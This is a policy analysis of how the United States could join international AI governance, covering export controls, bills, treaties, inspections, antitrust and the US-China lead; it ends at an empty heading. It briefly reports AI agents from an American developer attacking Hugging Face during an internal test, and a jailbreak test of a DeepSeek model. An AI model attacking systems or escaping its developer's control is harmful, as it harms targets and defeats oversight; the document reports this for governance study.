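But export law covers transfers to foreigners, whether abroad or in the United States. It gives officials little power to limit the size of a model that an American company trains at home for its own use. The government could use it to stop a model from being transferred to foreigners, but not to enforce the hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on American developers.

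The suspension is also a further reason for other governments not to rely on access to American models.

Chips give the United States more leverage abroad. The Commerce Department can restrict many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that in mid-November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The ten countries that signed the San Francisco declaration that month agreed to cooperate in enforcing one another's rules on sensitive technology. An agreement that tracks chips from the factory would also need Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but neither signed the declaration.

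### The bills in Congress

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if it became law, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, covers companies' internal risk management, governance and independent evaluation. It resembles the Accord but would be binding. The Chip Security Act, which covers location checks, has also passed its House committee.

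Any bill that hasn't passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won new majorities in November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). They may be more willing to regulate, but they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

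### Level one: joint research and testing

At the first level, governments would develop tests and verification equipment together and compare their results. They would not promise to limit anything.

CAISI would need about $80 million a year to match UK AISI's budget. The extra $70 million would buy around 2,300 H100s, a small fraction of a frontier training cluster. If CAISI spent half of the $80 million on computing, the other half would pay for about 130 people. Some could take part in the Network's joint exercises, and others could prototype network taps and sensors.

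CAISI already has the access it needs for its own tests, but it would need the developer's consent to share a model or confidential results with another country's testers. Intelligence agencies would mainly supply expertise on weapons and cyberattacks. The United States would not have to use chip supplies to pressure anyone, though it would help if Nvidia opened its security features to outside researchers.

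The United States could begin work with allies under present law, but work with China is more restricted. The two countries' science agreement, renewed in December 2024, covers only basic research. For years Congress has also barred the White House science office from spending money on joint work with China unless the office gives notice and certifies that the work poses no security risk. That restriction doesn't apply to the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, or to the Commerce Department.

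Export controls could also apply to technical details that Americans share with Chinese testers, but generally not to published research. The simplest way to share testing methods with China is therefore to publish them. CAISI, which has stopped publishing its assessments, could start by publishing its testing methods, without waiting for Congress.

### Level two: reporting incidents and large training runs

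The second level needs information that the federal government doesn't reliably get. Biden required reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry, but Congress has to renew that part of the act periodically. Trump revoked Biden's order and later signed his own, on 2 June 2026, for voluntary reviews of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported.

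A lasting duty to report would need its own law, and the wording would affect which incidents are covered. OpenAI, for example, proposed that companies report serious incidents "involving deployed models", which could leave out the attack on Hugging Face because it happened during an internal test. The law would have to cover internal models and require advance notice of large training runs, including each run's expected size and the number and location of the chips.

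Congress would also have to decide what information officials may share with foreign governments. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Congress could list the few facts that officials may share and require them to keep the rest within the US government.

A small staff could handle the work, since few models yet exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Covering the incident channel for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people per post, or about five to allow for holidays and sickness. Two posts, one technical and one diplomatic, would need about ten. Including engineers to question the companies and analysts to read the reports, the office might need very roughly 50 people and $15 million a year.

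Intelligence agencies would have a larger role because they would have to check China's reports. Clayton's position would help bring their evidence together, but Chinese officials might be less willing to report incidents to a body run by an intelligence chief.

The government could also use chip sales to get reports from companies abroad. It already attaches conditions to export licences, and it could require buyers to declare large training runs. This would work only for buyers that need American chips and have no easier supplier.

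Some of this could start now. Companies could report voluntarily through Michael's system, and American and Chinese officials could alert each other without a treaty. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that such messages still went mostly through senior officials in mid-November.

### Level three: limits that inspectors check

In a larger role, the United States would accept a limit on AI training by its own companies and let others check that they comply. No federal law was written for that purpose, so Congress would have to authorise the limit, the inspections and the penalties.

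Inspectors would be fairly cheap. The 26 teams needed to visit every data centre above 10 MW in a year would cost about $47 million, assuming six people per team at $300,000 per person. For comparison, the IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year on nuclear verification. The monitoring equipment is much harder to price, and replacing existing chips with more secure ones would cost far more than the inspections.

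Inspectors would need continuous access to large data centres, samples of the work done there and interviews with staff. Intelligence agencies would have to give inspectors tips about undeclared sites in a form they could use without exposing a source. The United States would also need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and China to admit inspectors to chip factories and equipment makers.

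Past arms control treaties suggest that inspections take longer to start at private companies than at military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and inspectors were visiting military sites by the following July. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the first inspection of a commercial American chemical plant took place only in 2000. The Senate took four years to approve the convention, Congress took another year and a half to pass the law that applied it to companies, and the Commerce Department then had to write the rules.

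A seven-year delay would probably be too long for an agreement on AI. Congress could shorten it by passing an inspection law before negotiators finish the agreement. In the meantime, an American company could invite British or Japanese inspectors to test the checks at one of its data centres.

### Political commitment, executive agreement or treaty?

A president can make a political commitment alone. Because it isn't legally binding, it can be made quickly and can include details that governments want to change often. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. A political commitment would suit joint research or a channel for communicating about incidents, where neither side loses much if the other withdraws.

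An executive agreement is binding under international law but does not go to the Senate as a treaty. A president can conclude one alone if it stays within his constitutional powers or powers that Congress has already given him. Otherwise, he needs the approval of both houses of Congress. Both houses approved the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers.

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. New START, the last treaty limiting long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, got 71 votes in 2010, but the treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 in 1999. Even with the new Democratic majorities, a treaty would need many Republican votes.

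Under a 1961 law, the president cannot commit the United States to limit its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether a civilian training run counts as a weapon, but the law would probably apply to an agreement that also covered military AI.

A treaty may need more than the Senate's approval. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law. A treaty on training limits would almost certainly need such a law to bind OpenAI or Google, so the House would have to agree too. Ordinary legislation usually needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so one bill that approved the agreement and made its limits binding on companies would need seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty.

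A treaty would show broader support, which might reassure other governments, but it wouldn't bind a later president much more firmly. Trump withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty without asking the Senate.

### Can the government admit foreign inspectors?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. A judge can approve the visit without any suspicion of that particular employer if it follows a neutral inspection plan.

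Congress used the same approach for chemical weapons in a 1998 law, which lets foreign inspectors enter a private plant with the owner's consent or a warrant that the US government obtains. Officials from the Commerce Department bureau that controls AI chip exports accompany the inspectors, so the bureau already has experience with foreign inspections of American companies.

Two US exceptions to the chemical weapons rules would matter for AI. The president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security, although the convention gives no general right to refuse. If an AI agreement allowed such refusals, the Chinese government could refuse too, so a refusal would have to trigger some other check or count against the country that refused. The Senate also insisted that inspectors could not take chemical samples to foreign laboratories. That restriction fits the proposed checks on AI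 quite well, since only the verdict would leave the host's building.

The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to compensate a company if it takes or reveals them. A leak of frontier model weights could lead to a claim for billions of dollars. The law should therefore forbid inspectors to copy weights, limit what they can see, and specify who pays if they leak anything.

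Classified work is even harder to open to inspection. Under its agreement with the IAEA, the United States can keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance. The same exemption for AI would leave open the military loophole in existing agreements. A compromise might let inspectors count chips and measure power use at military sites without examining the work done there. They would then know how much computing was outside the agreement, but not what it was for.

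### May companies agree to slow down?

A company can legally pause training larger models on its own, even if a rival then does the same, but an agreement between them to pause could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal among competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Two companies that promised each other not to train larger models for six months would be taking a serious legal risk.

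Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on price competition among its members, which the engineers had defended by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had chosen competition as its policy, and that an association could not set that policy aside on the ground that competition was unsafe. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different, but their argument would sound similar to the engineers'.

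Crowell & Moring reported that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warned that the Accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may raise further antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, even if the Justice Department approves of the companies' conduct. The July letter is much safer because antitrust law generally doesn't punish people for petitioning the government.

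Companies can cooperate legally on some parts of the problem. Joint research gets gentler treatment under a law of 1984, and sharing test methods or information about attacks is much easier to defend than agreeing on a speed. To go further, they have three main options:

- **A government limit.** If Congress sets the same limit for everyone, the companies are obeying a law and need no agreement with each other.
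- **A supervised agreement.** The Defense Production Act protects some voluntary agreements that serve national defence, if the attorney general finds that no less restrictive agreement would do. The government used this for medical supplies during the pandemic. A slowdown would be a new and uncertain use.
- **A self-regulatory body.** Clayton may let the industry set one up for safety standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Stockbrokers have a similar body, but it works under a statute and a regulator that approves its rules. Without both, an AI version might look to a court like a cartel.

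A government limit is the safest of these options for the companies and the most useful in an international agreement, because it also binds a company that refuses to join. It would take the longest to pass. Congress could first protect narrower cooperation on incidents, tests and security, which OpenAI has asked for. That protection should exclude prices and release dates, since companies could use safety meetings to coordinate them.

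### What could begin now?

| | Joint research and testing | Mutual reporting | Verified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | About $80 million a year to match UK AISI | Perhaps $15 million a year more | About $47 million a year for inspectors worldwide; equipment could cost billions |
| **Staff** | About 130 | About 50 | Over 150 inspectors worldwide, plus American escorts |
| **Access to companies** | Voluntary, as now | Compulsory reports, including on internal models | Data centres, samples of work and interviews |
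| **Intelligence** | Expertise for secret tests | Checks on China's reports | Tips about undeclared sites |
| **Chip leverage** | None needed | Reporting as a condition of export licences | Tracking from the factory, with Taiwan, the Netherlands and others |
| **Suitable legal form** | Political commitment | Political commitment or executive agreement, plus a reporting law | Treaty or agreement approved by Congress, plus an inspection law |
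| **Possible under present law?** | Yes with allies; limited with China | Partly: voluntary reports and incident alerts | No, except trials at sites whose owners volunteer |

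## Would taking part cost the United States its lead over China?

Congress could remove most of these legal obstacles, but it has little reason to try if a larger American role would help China catch up. Axios reported in July that American labs and policymakers feared that a slowdown by the United States alone would let China take the lead in frontier AI. That fear is reasonable, but the employees' letter asked for an international effort. The risk to the United States depends on how far ahead it is, whether China would slow down too, and what each side would learn about the other.

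### The case for protecting the lead

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the best protection against foreign AI was for American labs to keep a substantial lead, and he compared the labs to a shield, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). He was referring to Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

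Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. Instead, Firefox's developers got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months therefore helps defenders, at least when the leader shares its model with them.

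The lead may also give developers time for caution. A developer a year ahead can spend three months on safety work and still be nine months ahead. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because rivals in a tight race would feel forced to abandon caution.

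People who hold this view see several dangers in an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. Talks could also help China catch up if it obtained chips in return for promises that nobody could check. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Inspections could also expose trade secrets, which was one reason the United States rejected them under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

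Opponents of an international effort cannot easily cite Anthropic in support of their position. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if the United States has a large lead. It also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It measured how long Chinese developers took to match American results across many benchmarks. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated that openly available models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this estimate is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months"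 and called such estimates uncertain.

These figures mostly depend on models that outsiders can test, so a strong unreleased model on either side could make the real gap larger or smaller. They also predate the acceleration that Amodei described in September. When progress is faster, a seven-month lag means a larger difference in ability.

The gap in chips is much wider. According to an analysis of company roadmaps cited by Anthropic, Huawei would produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's forecast of the two companies' memory supplies, mentioned earlier, shows Nvidia's advantage shrinking. The two forecasts cover different parts of a chip and different years, so they don't settle whether the gap will widen or narrow. Both also count only new production by two companies. The United States has only about five times as much total computing capacity as China,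 according to figures from The Korea Times.

The United States is far ahead in chips but only months ahead in models. Anthropic blames the narrow lead in models on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and loopholes in export controls. It thinks closing both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is possible, but American controls on advanced chips, which date from 2022, had not produced a lead that large by early 2026. Nobody can observe how small the lead would have been without them.

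### What would a slowdown do to the lead?

Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. A simple calculation supports him if China slows down too. The calculation assumes that the United States is seven months ahead and measures progress in months at today's speed.

| Over one year | American progress | Chinese progress | Lead at the end |
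|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Both go at half speed | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Both promise half speed, but China secretly goes at three-quarters | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Only the United States goes at half speed | 6 | 12 | 1 |

In a mutual slowdown, China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach the current US level, so defenders would have twice as long to repair their software. Secret cheating would shorten the US lead by three months over a year, or by about six weeks if it were caught after six months. That loss would matter less to a country with a lead of 24 months than to one with a lead of four, which supports Anthropic's preference for negotiating from a large lead.

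A one-sided slowdown would shrink the American lead as much as opponents say, unless Chinese developers depend on American ones. If half of China's progress came from copying new American models, halving the speed of American progress would slow China's to three-quarters of its current rate, and the lead after a year would be four months instead of one. Anthropic's complaint about distillation is evidence of such copying, so it makes even a one-sided slowdown look somewhat less dangerous. But copying can only bring China level with the best American models.

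The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing only American development would be quite valuable despite the threat from China. A pause in training would not put the American advantage in chips at risk, because companies would keep their chips and could use those freed from frontier development to serve customers or do safety research.

### Whom does a lead protect?

A lead helps against foreign attackers, but it does not stop a country's own systems from escaping control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading American developer, and the US lead over China did not prevent the attack. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what the model is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back, as Amodei wrote in November.

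Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asked which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. A small advantage on a benchmark does not obviously turn into military domination, because factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he saw no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

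Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead gives the leader time to be careful, but that helps only if the leader uses the time that way. Anthropic has promised to delay some dangerous models when it has a significant lead, so a larger lead would make that promise more likely to apply. The US government has made no similar promise. Bessent's plan was constant innovation and access to the best chips, with no turning back.

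Supporters also see the lead as bargaining power that could shrink, because China now needs chips that the United States and its allies control but would need them less if its own chips improved. Waiting for a larger lead is also risky. Anthropic's paper sets a goal of a commanding lead by 2028, but Amodei fears that swarms of agents could become dangerous before then. However, Chris McGuire thinks that China's hope of catching up complicates cooperation, so a larger lead might make China more willing to deal.

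Building the tools would not commit anyone to slowing down. Mowshowitz wrote that until the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because it was premature and the tools were poor, but that he already wanted better tools. Governments might feel pressure to use the tools once they existed, but binding limits would still need a separate decision by Congress.

### Would China agree to slow down?

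China's government has rejected the American proposals so far. In September, when reporters asked about calls for a slowdown, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported that the ministry wanted AI development to be "open and inclusive". Mint also reported that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown.

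The ministry's answer doesn't fit very well with Trump's suggestion that China might be among those hoping to stop American AI. It also doesn't show that China would reject a fair agreement, because Amodei's plan would have slowed frontier AI development while restricting China's chips. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from Russian state media, quoted Chinese experts who thought both American supporters and opponents of a slowdown wanted to contain China. Nobody seems to have publicly offered Beijing equal limits with equal inspections.

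Xi's own statements leave more room for cooperation. Besides urging Trump in Shenzhen to work with China on AI's risks, he called in July for a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo performance by one country, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But he was talking mostly about access to the technology, and he supported help for developing countries and open models, which would make a limit harder to enforce.

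China already regulates AI companies strictly at home. Since 2023, developers of many public chatbots have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. In September, China's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework, which warns of more sophisticated cyberattacks and calls for monitoring whether AI could outgrow human control. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg reported in *Китай отговори* that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned of threats to political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. It also reported that Beijing treats domestic regulation and international competition as separate matters and is unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

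These rules show that Beijing could quickly impose a limit on its companies if it wanted to. They are weak evidence that it wants to, since they mostly cover content and public services and set no limit on training. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, according to Anthropic. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are a good reason to worry about Chinese safeguards, but they don't show whether the government would honour an agreement.

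### How much would cooperation reveal?

The leakage argument is too broad, because the activities it covers differ widely in how much they reveal. Publishing a testing method reveals much less than letting a foreign inspector read a company's code.

| | What the other side normally learns | Most damaging leak | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint testing** | Methods, and any scores the two sides agree to share | Secret weapons questions, or ways to get more out of a model | Keep models and sensitive questions at home |
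| **Incident notices** | The time, the systems affected and whether the developer has regained control | An unrepaired software flaw | Send technical details only after the repair |
| **Inspections** | Number of chips, power use and type of work | New training methods or the weights | Let machines compare the records and release only a verdict |

Joint testing carries some risk, because a harness that improves a model's test scores also makes the model more useful to its owner. American testers might therefore share how they score a test and withhold their best harness, though the results would then be harder to compare.

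An early incident notice can be so short that it reveals little more than that an embarrassing incident happened. Later public reports on the Hugging Face attack revealed far more than a first notice would have.

Inspections carry the largest risk. A model's weights are easier to protect than its training methods because the weights are so big. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up about a terabyte. If the inspectors' equipment could send out only 1,000 bits a second, copying the weights would take roughly 250 years. A new training method might fit in a sentence that an inspector could remember. Checks on power use are therefore much safer for the host than inspections that let foreign officials read code.

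Equal access would also hurt the leader more, since Chinese inspectors would probably have more to learn in an American lab than American inspectors would in a Chinese one. But American companies are already losing secrets. Anthropic says Chinese labs carry out large-scale distillation, and Situational Awareness warned in 2024 that China had a clear path to becoming competitive unless American labs greatly improved their security. The extra leakage from an inspection should be compared with what is already getting out. Companies that improved their security to prepare for inspectors would also make ordinary theft harder.

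### The chip rule of November 2026

American export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could apparently still rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of American AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to China.

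The Commerce Department released a rule against this on 16 November. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with a headquarters or parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count together, and the rule can apply to chips that are already installed. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil and the four Asian countries now generally need licences too. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

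The BIS rule's threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore restricts far more than the hypothetical limit on frontier training would.

Export controls could help an agreement. Suppliers now have to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Inspectors would need much the same information. The United States could also offer licences in return for monitoring, for example by letting a Chinese company rent 20,000 chips at a site that admits inspectors. If the company broke the rules, Washington could withdraw the licence on its own.

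### Leverage or obstacle?

So far the rule has mainly been an obstacle. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, warned that the dispute might affect the first AI safety talks. China also has leverage, which it used in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths that American manufacturers need.

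Bessent kept chip controls out of the September talks, which made it easier to agree on an incident channel. But the Treasury leads those talks and also directed the writing of the November rule with the National Security Council, so Chinese negotiators can hardly treat the two subjects as unrelated.

A restriction works as leverage only if the government is willing to relax it. Infobae reported that Bessent told CNBC nobody should expect changes, and that the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy. If that decision is firm, China has nothing to gain on chips by accepting limits. If it is open to negotiation, the licences could be among the strongest inducements the United States has. Chhabra's warning also applies, because any chips the United States trades for an agreement would still make China stronger if the agreement failed.

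The leverage may be weakening. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chip family that includes the H200 to China, and Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China built its own chips. He thinks China is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. Chinese companies may have ordered few because they were renting better American chips abroad, not because they no longer need American chips. The new rule should show which explanation is right. If Chinese developers fall further behind during 2027, they probably depended on rented chips.

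The rule might not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to say its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought its existing powers were not enough.

### What would change each side's mind?

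Much of the disagreement is about facts that governments and companies could investigate.

- **Leakage.** A company could plant a fake trade secret in a data centre and invite a skilled team, posing as inspectors, to get it out. If the team failed repeatedly, opponents would have less reason to fear inspections. If it succeeded using only the permitted access, supporters should give up that kind of inspection.
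- **Chinese intentions.** Opponents should take Beijing more seriously if it let foreign inspectors put sensors in even one large data centre. If it refused equal terms, or hid a serious incident after agreeing to report it, supporters would have to accept that a verified limit was out of reach for now.
- **Dependence on American models.** If better protection against distillation made Chinese progress slow down sharply, an American slowdown would look less risky. If Chinese developers kept up without copying, or overtook American ones using their own chips, the case for slowing down alone would be much weaker.
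- **Control of American systems.** Another attack like the one on Hugging Face, with serious damage, would show that a lead is a poor shield against a country's own AI. Supporters would have less reason to want a slowdown if outside evaluators found that such failures were becoming rare while development continued at full speed.

The United States could begin to find out China's intentions without a treaty by offering a Chinese company one of the new licences on condition that it accepts monitoring.

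## Would an international effort make AI safer, and who would control it?

Even if China were willing and the American lead were safe, an international effort could be a mistake. Some critics think it is too early. Others think it would be too weak to matter, or strong enough to be dangerous. Others object to who would run it. A change that addresses one of these objections often strengthens another.

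### Is AI research about to speed up?

The July letter rests on the belief that companies could be close to automating AI research. Many people at these companies share that belief. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz, that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder to find. OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems.

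Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Claude Code produces 80% of Anthropic's code, but research also requires ideas, scarce chips and time to run experiments. If AI does a share s of a project instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If writing code takes a quarter of the time, automating 80% of it saves a fifth of the total, so the project goes only 1.25 times as fast.

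| Share of the project that AI does instantly | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but the result is a reason to measure AI's effects rather than rely on users' impressions.

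The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best-known doubters, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. That is a good argument about the economy, but it applies less well to an AI company, which can adopt its own tools overnight. The table also shows most of the acceleration coming when the last human tasks disappear, so slow progress until then would not rule out a sudden change.

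OpenAI admits that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards self-improvement. Outsiders therefore can't settle the question yet. Better measurement is one of the first things an international effort could pay for.

### What if the doubters are right?

The first two levels of a larger American role, joint testing and mutual reporting, would cost very roughly $95 million a year, or $475 million over five years. If research never accelerated, governments would still have better tests for hacking and faster warning of incidents. If research did accelerate and could cause a $100 billion disaster, this work would pay for itself if it made that disaster about half a percentage point less likely.

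Waiting is also risky, because governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, as *The Closing Window* (2026) warns. They will probably also have more developers to restrain as computing needs fall. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Chatham House expect meaningful coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, governments have to build those institutions before they can agree on how to use them.

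Governments could reassure doubters by building the tools now but agreeing that limits begin only when a measure of automated research passes a set level. The limits might then begin too late. If research were moving at five times today's speed, three months spent confirming that the level had been passed would allow 15 months of progress at today's rate. The measure would also rely on company data, which a developer close to the level would have reason to distort.

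### Could talks take the place of rules?

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO and the OECD, worries that the industry's proposals are too weak. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, she welcomed a slowdown but suspected that Amodei's plan could pre-empt government regulation just as pressure for it was growing. She had the same concern about a standards body that Demis Hassabis was developing as a partnership between companies and government, because the companies would have too much influence over its funding and organisation.

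The White House Accord is a good example of what she fears. Görgen (2026) pointed out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. OpenAI's proposed federal law would be binding, but it would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI wants Congress to build on those laws. If Congress passed weaker requirements instead, developers could escape New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

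Weak rules are already common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

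The usual reply is that voluntary practice becomes law, as safety frameworks did in California. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* gives another encouraging precedent, the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are not a treaty, but banks are wary of countries on its published lists, so governments work hard to get off them. Voluntary commitments can also be abandoned, as Anthropic's pledge to pause was.

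An agreement could reduce the danger by leaving stricter national and state laws in force and by letting voluntary terms expire after, say, two years unless governments replace them with binding ones. But companies might disclose less during those two years, knowing lawmakers would use the information to write the rules. If Congress missed the deadline, the government could also lose the voluntary testing it has now.

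### Could governments turn the tools against people?

*A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, from the opinion newsletter Dossier, expects the letter's signatories to staff an international committee and decide what everyone else may build. The letter proposes no such committee. But people who take the dangers of AI very seriously also worry about concentrated power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that considers a long moratorium, concedes that central control of computing "poses a major risk of authoritarian control."

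Officials could use a register of chips to see who has computing power, software that scans requests to see what people use it for, and a remote lock to stop that use. A government could use the same three tools to find an opposition newspaper's AI system, read its requests and switch it off. The US government can already do something like the last step. When it suspended Anthropic's models in June, two of them were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

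An unrestrained race could also concentrate power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the extreme case in which one country, company or even person gains almost all global power, perhaps through an automated army or an overwhelming economic lead. Whoever was briefly ahead could also shape national and international regulation to make their advantage last. This risk is a reason to pace AI development, but those who write the pacing rules could equally use them to entrench their own advantage.

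Anton Leicht, a policy writer, thinks governments will take more control of frontier AI whatever anyone prefers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht therefore looks for security measures that spread some of the power. One way to limit that power is to keep an agreement's scope narrow. Inspectors could count chips and check large training runs but never read the public's requests, and the agreement could prohibit remote locks. A narrow scope would also suit the signatory Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who, The Decoder reported, hopes the governance tools won't become sprawling or excessive.

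However, automated research runs largely as inference, so inspectors who can't read requests would miss much of it. Inspectors could be allowed to read only the requests that developers' own research teams make. A dishonest developer could then disguise its research as work for a customer, but ordinary users would keep their privacy.

A sunset clause, which ends an agreement unless its members renew it, would keep emergency powers from becoming permanent by neglect. It also makes the agreement more fragile. If each renewal has a 90% chance of succeeding, an agreement with two-year terms has about a 66% chance of lasting ten years, because it needs four renewals (0.9⁴). With five-year terms it needs only one, so the chance is 90%. A government planning to cheat could also prepare in secret and wait for the agreement to expire.

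### Would the largest companies gain?

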